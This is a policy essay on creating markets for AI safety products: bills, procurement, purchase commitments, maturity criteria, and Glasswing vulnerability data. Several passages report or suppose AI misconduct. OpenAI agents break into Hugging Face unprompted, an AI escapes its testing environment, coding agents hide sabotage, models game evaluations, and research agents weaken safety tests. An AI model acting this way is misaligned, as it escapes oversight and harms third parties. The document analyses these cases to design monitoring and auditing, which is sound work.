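Three federal proposals were under discussion in early December 2026. Trahan had published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third, the SAFE AI Act, was a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

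| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with testing before internal or external use |
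| Likely effect on private sellers | Creates customers for verifiers | Creates customers for verifiers | Few customers for verifiers, perhaps more for safeguards |

The last row is a judgment. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but it would do the least for companies that sell evaluations, because the government would do the testing itself. It could still increase demand for monitoring and security, since it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

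None of these proposals had become law. Any that haven't passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. SAFE had one Republican backer and the other two had none.

States have moved faster. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. In December, California legislators proposed placing independent safety auditors inside frontier developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Some states are also building voluntary verification markets for everyday risks such as unreliable business agents, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

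The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign a July 2025 code of practice agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Because a shortage of qualified evaluators excuses developers from hiring one, the code creates more demand as more of them enter the market.

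### The case against mandates

Cost is the most common objection, but it is a weak one against the July version of FRONTIER. A developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years spends about $333 million a year, so a $1 million audit would add 0.3 per cent to that year's spending. The objection is stronger against a rule that covers every business using AI. If 100,000 small firms each had to buy a $20,000 audit every year, they would spend $2 billion a year, mostly on checking systems that could do little harm.

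A more serious worry is that legislators will require a test before anyone has a good one. According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese standard calls for at least 500 test questions that a chatbot should refuse to answer and 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. A developer can easily tell whether its model has passed, but it can also train the model to handle that kind of question without making it safer in other ways. Once companies have paid to meet a standard, they and their auditors have reasons to resist a better one.

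Mandates can also favour large companies, which have lawyers to deal with the rules and lobbyists to help write them. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to legislators was much weaker than FRONTIER and put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Licensing could also protect established verifiers if only firms with a long record can get a licence.

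A weak mandate may displace a stronger one. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for auditing frontier AI. The November revision dropped this restriction, but the Great American AI Act, a separate draft, would still override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

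These objections are mostly reasons to write narrow mandates. Even without an agreed pass mark for evaluations, a law can require developers to give evaluators access and to report incidents. It can also apply only to the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe.

### Procurement

A large customer can create demand without a new law by refusing to buy AI from suppliers that lack a particular certificate or audit. To persuade the $800 billion developer to comply, customers would have to threaten more than $160 million of its yearly profit, which at a 40 per cent profit margin means more than $400 million of yearly sales. Few customers spend that much with one developer, but several governments and banks acting together might.

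Procurement can create demand for AI safety only if poor products fail certification and the customer is willing to go without a product that isn't certified. The customer may have fewer suppliers to choose from and pay higher prices, since suppliers pass on the cost of certification.

Since October 2014 the UK government has required suppliers that handle certain personal data to hold a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials. A small firm can get one for a few hundred pounds, so the rule is easy to apply widely, but it covers only simple precautions. The US Department of Defense set a much more demanding rule, requiring contractors with sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements from the end of 2017. It largely relied on contractors to vouch for their own compliance. Its inspectors later found that many hadn't complied, so without verification the rule had mostly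 created demand for paperwork. The department then designed a scheme with outside assessors, which only began to appear in contracts in November 2025.

Procurement creates the least demand for safety when the customer depends more on the supplier than the reverse. A defence ministry that relies on one of three leading models may exempt it from safety requirements rather than lose access. Private customers also have little reason to ask about risks to third parties. Governments have more reason to ask, because those third parties include their citizens.

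### The $1.5 billion vaccine commitment

The first three tools mostly help products that already exist. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or to subsidize its price, once it meets a stated specification. The best-known example was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year. A vaccine had been available in the United States since 2000, but it was expensive, didn't cover some of the strains common in Africa and Asia, and came from factories too small to supply poor countries.

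The commitment worked as follows:

1. In 2007 Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion. The final terms took effect in 2009.
2. Experts wrote a specification. A vaccine had to cover strains responsible for at least 60 per cent of serious cases in the target region, including three named strains, and meet standards for safety and ease of use.
3. Each manufacturer promised to supply a yearly quantity for ten years, and could earn a matching share of the fund. The target was 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million in 2010, or 15 per cent, which entitled each to $225 million.
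4. Manufacturers received $7 for each early dose, of which $3.50 came from the fund. Each company's $225 million would pay for about 64 million top-ups, roughly a fifth of the 300 million doses it had promised.
5. After that, they could charge no more than $3.50 a dose for the rest of the ten years. Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, paid most of this price, and the countries paid the rest.

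Apart from some guaranteed orders in the first three years, manufacturers earned money only when countries asked for the vaccine, which gave them a reason to make one that health workers could use.

In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the programme had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer had helped to develop the idea, so he had a stake in its success. They also found that vaccination in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years faster for pneumococcus than for rotavirus, which had no such commitment. By then an Indian manufacturer had joined the programme, at $2 a dose.

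It is much less clear how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. GSK and Pfizer already had suitable vaccines in late development, so the fund probably paid for factories and lower prices more than for invention. Gavi might have bought the vaccine anyway. Rotavirus vaccines had their own supply problems, so they are an imperfect comparison. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the scheme overpaid two rich companies. If the $1.5 billion caused all 700,000 lives to be saved, it cost about $2,100 for each. If it caused a fifth of them, the figure is about $10,700, which is still low. (Neither figure includes what Gavi and the countries paid for the doses.)

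### A commitment for a sabotage monitor

An equivalent for AI could pay for a monitor that detects hidden sabotage by coding agents. Ordinary customers have little reason to pay for this yet, and vendors have little reason to build it. All the figures in this draft are illustrative.

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Money | Governments and foundations put $300 million into a fund that they can't withdraw for five years |
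| Specification | The monitor catches at least 90 per cent of hidden sabotage in secret tests, with at most one false alarm per 10,000 honest sessions |
| Testers | An independent body writes new tests every six months, using newly released models and attackers who know how the monitor works |
| Price | Customers pay $50,000 a year, and the fund adds $50,000 for each of the first 6,000 yearly licences |
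| Seller's promise | After the top-ups end, it sells the monitor for at most $50,000 a year for five more years |
| Competition | No seller gets more than half the fund |
| Failure | If nobody passes within five years, the funders get their money back |

The customer's $50,000 matters because it shows that somebody wants the product. If few customers will pay even half the price, the fund keeps most of its money.

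The limit on false alarms matters as much as the detection rate. A company running a million sessions a day would get up to 100 false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate. At one false alarm per 100 sessions, the company would get 10,000 a day, and staff would soon ignore them.

The specification is the hardest part to get right. Scientists could test a vaccine by measuring children's antibodies, but an AI system might change its behavior to pass a test. There are hardly any known cases of an AI system deliberately hiding serious sabotage, so testers would have to create examples by instructing or training models to misbehave. A monitor that catches these models might miss one that developed a hidden goal on its own. Sellers would also build their monitors to pass the test, whether or not that helped customers.

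A monitor could also score well by luck. One that catches 85 per cent of cases on average has about a 3 per cent chance of catching at least 90 per cent in a 200-case test. If the seller can enter ten times with fresh cases, the chance of at least one such score rises to roughly one in four. The rules would need to limit attempts or use many more cases.

Testers also need freedom to change the tests as AI changes, but a seller won't invest $50 million if the testers can raise the standard whenever somebody is about to meet it. One compromise is to fix the required percentages for five years and let the testers change only the test cases. The promise then stays credible, though a new kind of AI might still make the specification obsolete.

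### Prizes and grants

A prize pays once for a result, whether or not anyone buys the product. That suits discoveries that anyone can copy, such as a new interpretability method. But a prize needs a good specification too. In 1714 Parliament offered £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree. The offer set a clear number for accuracy but otherwise required only that the method be "practicable and useful". John Harrison's clock was far more accurate than required on a voyage to Barbados in 1764, but the judges wanted proof that other clockmakers could copy it. They awarded Harrison half the prize in 1765, and he got most of the rest only in 1773, after appealing to the king and Parliament.

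DARPA, the US defence research agency, handled this better in a competition. It planted flaws in widely used software and offered prizes for AI systems that could find and fix them. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws, and the winning team received $4 million. The organisers could score the entries easily because they knew where they had put the flaws.

Grants pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so they don't need a specification. They also let researchers without savings take part. But the funder bears the cost of failure and has to choose the right people. For problems that nobody can measure yet, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, grants should probably come first. One of their purposes should be to produce a test that a later prize or purchase commitment could use.

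### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, though nobody had told them to attack it.

When FRONTIER's sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, co-sponsor Erin Houchin spoke of an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week", according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The accident probably added urgency, but the sponsors' June draft already included compulsory verification. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, notes that the deadline for reporting an incident had fallen from 15 days in the earlier draft to 72 hours, and calls this sensible in light of that week's events.

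The pressure continued into the autumn. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited developers' loss of control over rogue agents and supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies. Two days later, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. More than four months after the break-in, Congress had still passed none of these proposals. The FAA had required ground-proximity warnings within weeks of the 1974 crash near Dulles, but it already had the power to require them, and there was agreement on what they should do.

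The courts may create some demand. The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins on that argument, every developer that tests hacking agents will have a stronger reason to buy better containment and monitoring. But the case could take years, and a settlement might leave the question of liability undecided.

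The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has done less to create demand, because signatories could keep their promises without buying anything. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The clearest change in purchasing came from the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They had signed a more general accord in September. The new commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could sign a contract in December and learn little from the audit for a year.

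Such promises may not be entirely voluntary. In August the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the administration's framework for frontier models was voluntary in name only. If so, the six companies' demand for auditors comes largely from one source, pressure from the White House, and could disappear if the White House loses interest.

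Businesses were also buying more protection from rogue agents, and sellers such as Palo Alto Networks used the summer's incidents to promote it. But the market for agents was growing quickly anyway, so it is hard to say how many customers bought protection because of the incidents.

The accident has therefore made outside audits of frontier developers normal much sooner than expected and helped vendors sell monitoring to businesses. It has done little to settle what an auditor should check or to guarantee that developers will keep paying for audits.

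### Matching the tool to the cause

The best tool depends on why buyers aren't paying. The table pairs each cause with the tool to try first.

| Why demand is weak | Tool | What must exist first | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm falls on outsiders, but the firm could pay for it | Liability | Proof of what caused the harm | Lawyers cost less than safeguards |
| The harm exceeds the firm's assets, or the firm underestimates it | Mandate | A test of compliance and a body to enforce it | Verifiers compete to be lenient |
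| Each firm fears falling behind its rivals | Mandate that covers them all | The same | Some rivals are outside the law's reach |
| Buyers can't judge quality | Procurement tied to a certificate | A certificate that poor products fail | Box-ticking |
| Sellers doubt that customers will come | Purchase commitment | A measurable specification | The product passes the test but doesn't work |
| Nobody knows how to build or measure the product | Grants, then a prize | Funders who can judge researchers | Years of work produce nothing usable |

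None of these tools is needed when the buyer bears the harm, can judge the product and can already buy it. Many guardrails for business chatbots now meet these conditions. Monitors for business agents mainly need certificates that customers can trust.

Nearly every cause applies to tests for deception in frontier models, so the order of the measures matters. A mandate that came first would make developers buy tests that don't work yet. Grants should first fund better measurement. A purchase commitment or prize should then reward tests that find planted goals, and a law should require those tests once they exist. These steps could take longer than developers take to build dangerous models. Legislators could shorten the process by immediately requiring developers to give outside evaluators access and to report incidents, since neither depends on a finished test. If SAFE passed in its present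 form, its 18-month delay would be a good time to fund the missing research.

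## Judging whether a safety market is mature

Grants, mandates and purchase commitments can start a market, but their sponsors need a way to tell when it no longer needs special help. A safety market is mature when it keeps supplying products that work, and people other than the buyers and sellers suffer less harm as a result. A mature market can still depend partly on a law, as long as officials routinely enforce it.

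A market's size is a poor guide to its maturity. AI assurance adds about £1 billion a year to the UK economy, yet in 2025 the UK government judged the market "not yet mature enough" to benefit fully from certified processes or accredited firms. The American nuclear industry's inspection body serves only a few dozen sites, but utilities have funded it for more than forty years.

### Ten signs of maturity

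| Item | Observable sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers return without subsidy | Most customers renew at full price once grants and free trials end | Historical cases |
| Buyers have several independent reasons | Most would keep paying if their strongest reason disappeared | Published |
| Buyers can compare quality, and poor sellers lose business | Two testers of one product get similar results, and sellers that do badly lose customers or certificates | Published |
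| Verifiers don't depend on the firms they check | No client provides a large share of a verifier's income or can block its findings | Published |
| Prices vary with risk | A safer customer pays noticeably less for insurance or gets better contract terms | Historical cases |
| Firms record and share losses | Insurers, sellers and researchers can use the same figures, including near misses | Both |
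| Responsibility for harm is clear | Lawyers can usually predict who will pay before a case reaches court | Historical cases |
| There are enough skilled suppliers | A buyer that rejects one supplier can hire another within months | Published |
| The market survives a large loss | A year later, customers can still buy the product at a price they will pay | Historical cases |
| Harm to outsiders falls | Fewer strangers suffer, and a comparison with non-users suggests the product is part of the reason | Historical cases |

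The item on independent reasons comes from Hobbhahn's idea of overdetermined demand. Most of the other published criteria come from Brundage and colleagues, who want independent auditors, comparable reports, a large and varied pool of audit firms, and a body that can revoke a bad auditor's credentials. Their criteria are for audits, so applying them to insurance or monitoring software extends them. The remaining items are inferences from a few older markets. For example, terrorism insurance seemed healthy until a single attack, and American boiler insurance grew for decades while explosions became more frequent.

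Setting the thresholds also requires judgment. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven of them to keep each below 15 per cent of its income, and at least eleven to keep each below 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI may have too few developers for auditors to meet those limits, and that a higher limit may be necessary.

Harm to outsiders needs to be measured both per AI agent and in total. If people use four times as many agents and accidents double, each agent causes half as many accidents on average, but twice as many people get hurt. The rate per agent helps to show whether safety products work, and the total helps to show whether the public is better off.

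Adding up the ten results would be misleading, because nine passes can't make up for a market that protects nobody.

### Funding, certificates, spending and takeovers

A large funding round reflects investors' hopes and can hide weak demand. A seller with $100 million in the bank can give its product away until the money runs out, and users on free trials are easy to mistake for paying customers.

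Certificates multiply fastest when they are easy to get, so the number issued is less informative than how many applicants failed and how many holders later lost their certificates. Buyers should also find out whether anyone has checked the certifier. When the UK published its assurance roadmap in September 2025, the national accreditation service UKAS was still developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management against ISO/IEC 42001.

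High spending can mean that protection has become more expensive. Many American companies paid twice as much for cyber insurance in 2021 as the year before without getting twice the protection.

Takeovers are ambiguous evidence that a market is mature. A large security company may buy a start-up because customers want its product, or because the start-up is running out of money and its engineers are available cheaply. Consolidation can also weaken a market that already works. Four firms have dominated the auditing of large American companies since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the Enron scandal. A regulator would find it hard to ban one of the four, because its clients would have few alternatives.

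### Thousands of software flaws and a few hundred fixes

The search for software flaws is a good example of activity that runs ahead of results. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and researchers access to its models so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

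| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers received reports of | 5,087 |
| Flaws whose reports maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Only the last stage makes software safer, and about 12 per cent of the reported flaws reach it. Even then, users have to install the patch.

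VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer fixes, 217. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of 4,866 more flaws, which would put the share fixed at about 4 per cent. The two counts are compatible because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains, VulnCheck counted only the patched flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its review by promoting its own products. The dashboard's 629 is probably the fairer count, but it still leaves more than 4,400 reported flaws without a known patch.

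The share has been rising. When Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard in May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent. They patched another 532 over the next 164 days, a little over three a day. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years. But some of those reports are false alarms, and others were too recent for anyone to have dealt with them.

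Finding more flaws won't help much until more people can check and fix them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that human review was the bottleneck. Poor reports make it worse by taking volunteers' time away from real flaws. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine.

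The models also overrate the severity of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

Even patches can be a misleading sign of maturity. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to patch six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, but the result is a reason to test patches as well as count them.

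The best measure would be the number of attacks prevented, but we can't get that from public records. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been unimportant, or maintainers may have fixed them in time. KIberblick points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly fix flaws in their own products, so the public figures probably understate what Glasswing has achieved.

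### Five markets in December 2026

The scores below are judgments. "Untested" means the market hasn't yet faced a large enough loss, and "unknown" means there is no good public evidence.

| Item | Security guardrails | Agent monitoring | Frontier model audits | Catastrophe cover | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers return without subsidy | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Several independent reasons | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
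| Comparable quality | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Independent verifiers | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Prices vary with risk | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Shared loss records | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Clear responsibility | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Enough skilled suppliers | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Survives a large loss | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes |
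| Harm to outsiders falls | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Partly |
| Confidence in the scores | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Fairly high |

**Security guardrails** are the most mature of the four AI markets. Buyers have several good reasons to pay and plenty of products to choose from. They can compare guardrails by attacking them, but no independent body publishes results that cover the whole market. The law often makes the buyer responsible for a leak, but the seller's liability is less clear.

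Whether guardrail customers will return is the hardest thing to judge. Palo Alto Networks gained most of its AI security customers after June, so those customers can't have reached a first annual renewal. By late 2027, renewal figures could move this score to a clear yes or a clear no. Insurers may already offer discounts for guardrails, but they don't publish them.

**Agent monitoring** has similar sales figures and the same problem with renewals. Most buyers still have only one main reason to pay. Few suppliers check for agents working against their owners, and customers have no agreed way to compare suppliers. Public databases record some accidents, but many others probably stay private.

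Responsibility is especially unclear when agents create other agents. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's instruction may be too general to make the user liable. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine an agent's apparent goals, its capacity to foresee harm and its safety design, and trace fault back to the people who made those choices. Until courts settle on such a method, buyers will struggle to know how much of their agents' damage they would have to pay for. The scores for monitoring are the least certain because customers and products are changing quickly.

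**Frontier model audits** have improved considerably since the end of 2025. At that time, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They assessed one model at one point in time, under a confidential contract, and depended on the developer's goodwill. Since then, some evaluators have gained much deeper access, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors. Stan reports that the six also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

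A promise to hire an auditor once is weak evidence of repeat demand, and donors still pay for some of the best work. White House pressure and the EU's code of practice give developers two separate reasons to buy, but developers can avoid either without much difficulty. Only a few specialist groups can do the work, and several of them already serve more than one developer. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* gives a discouraging answer for now, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

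The market only partly meets the criterion of independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR's unpaid reviews fit that description better than Accenture's paid work. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Evaluators that are independent of developers can still face doubts about their other ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work.

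**Cover for catastrophic harm** barely exists, so insurers can't use its price to reward safer developers. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that specialist AI policies mostly deal with frequent, limited losses, and that conventional insurance would struggle with severe or widely shared ones. Kenneally's company sells evidence to insurers, so it benefits if they seem to lack it. But Anthropic told investors much the same thing about its own insurance, so confidence in these scores is high.

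Computer security has taken decades to reach its current maturity scores. Customers now have several separate reasons to buy it, and most insurers stayed in the market through the ransomware wave of 2021. But suppliers still choose their own auditors, and reported losses haven't fallen even though some safeguards work.

### A good market for the wrong danger

A market can be mature and have almost no effect on a related danger. Kenneally also tested how far computer security protects people from AI, by checking whether any standard precaution against hackers would have helped in 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 cases none would have, and in the other 28 they would have helped only partly. Public reports aren't a random sample of accidents, but the result is plausible because a password check, for example, can't stop an authorised AI system from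 inventing a legal citation.

An AI safety market could go wrong in the same way. Suppose every business buys an excellent monitor that stops its agents from leaking data and deleting files. Customers renew, sellers compete, insurers offer discounts and courts know whom to hold liable. None of this would stop a frontier developer's most capable model from sabotaging the research meant to control it.

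Even the item on harm to outsiders could fail to reveal a growing risk of disaster. In an invented example, recorded harm from AI falls from $3 billion to $1 billion a year, while the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected harm from the disaster rises from $500 million to $5 billion a year, so total expected harm rises from $3.5 billion to $6 billion. Published losses would still show a fall of two-thirds, probably for many years.

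This objection is correct, and a stricter pass mark wouldn't answer it. Catastrophic risk needs a separate check for each kind of disaster:

1. Describe the failure precisely, such as a developer's research agents secretly weakening its safety tests.
2. Find a product that is supposed to stop it, and work out who would have to use that product.
3. Check whether those firms do use it, including the ones that take the most risks.
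4. Have outsiders stage the failure in a controlled test and see whether the product catches it.
5. Find out what the developer changed after a bad result.

If any step has no good answer, the market doesn't reliably protect people from that disaster. For hidden sabotage, some products exist and a few developers use them. The fourth step is the weakest, since a staged example may not resemble real sabotage.

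Some evidence on the last step is encouraging. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the UK and the United States found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines the same question using public evidence of companies' responses. Such evidence will always be incomplete, because a developer can ignore a warning without telling anyone. An auditor's contract should therefore allow the auditor to publish whether the developer acted on the main findings.

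### Work that needs a non-profit or a public body

Hobbhahn favours safety companies, but *The case for AGI safety products* lists several kinds of work that he thinks a market would damage. One is theory, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. Theory has no obvious customers, so a company doing it would be under pressure to switch to something that sells. Hobbhahn says much the same of AI governance research, except perhaps some consulting. For research that could earn a little money but would never grow enough to satisfy investors, he suggests a non-profit, a small consultancy or a loss-making part of a larger organisation.

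The table extends this reasoning to other work. The choices are judgments.

| Why a company is a poor fit | Who should do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use the result without paying | A non-profit or university | Theory of how AI systems acquire goals |
| Paying customers would pull the work towards everyday problems | A non-profit | Research on failures that no customer has met |
| The work needs legal powers or state secrets | A public body | Testing whether a model could help to build a nuclear weapon |
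| Everyone needs to rely on the same figures | A public body or an industry-wide non-profit | A register of AI losses and near misses |
| Every paying customer would prefer a lenient answer | A public body, or evaluators paid from a common fund | Deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release |

Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and to keep up with new models. They would rather have private auditors do most of the auditing while government sets minimum standards and punishes negligence, partly so that no single institution controls the oversight of AI. Their argument is weaker for the most dangerous models, because the public gets few of the usual benefits of competition when there are only a few auditors and developers.

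A non-profit can often move faster than a government and take on work that nobody will buy. But it can't force a developer to give it access, and it needs donors whom the public trusts. A public body can have the legal power to demand access, though a new government may cut its budget or change its priorities. For release decisions about the most capable models, legal power seems more important than speed, so a public body should make the final decision, even if it hires private testers.

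The type of organization best suited to a piece of work can also change. Hobbhahn compares AI safety to solar power, which depended on research institutes while scientific problems held it back, and on companies once the main obstacle was large-scale manufacturing. Interpretability may be making that shift now. A funder could review such projects every year or two, and help one become a company when meeting customers' demands would also improve the part of its work that guards against catastrophe.
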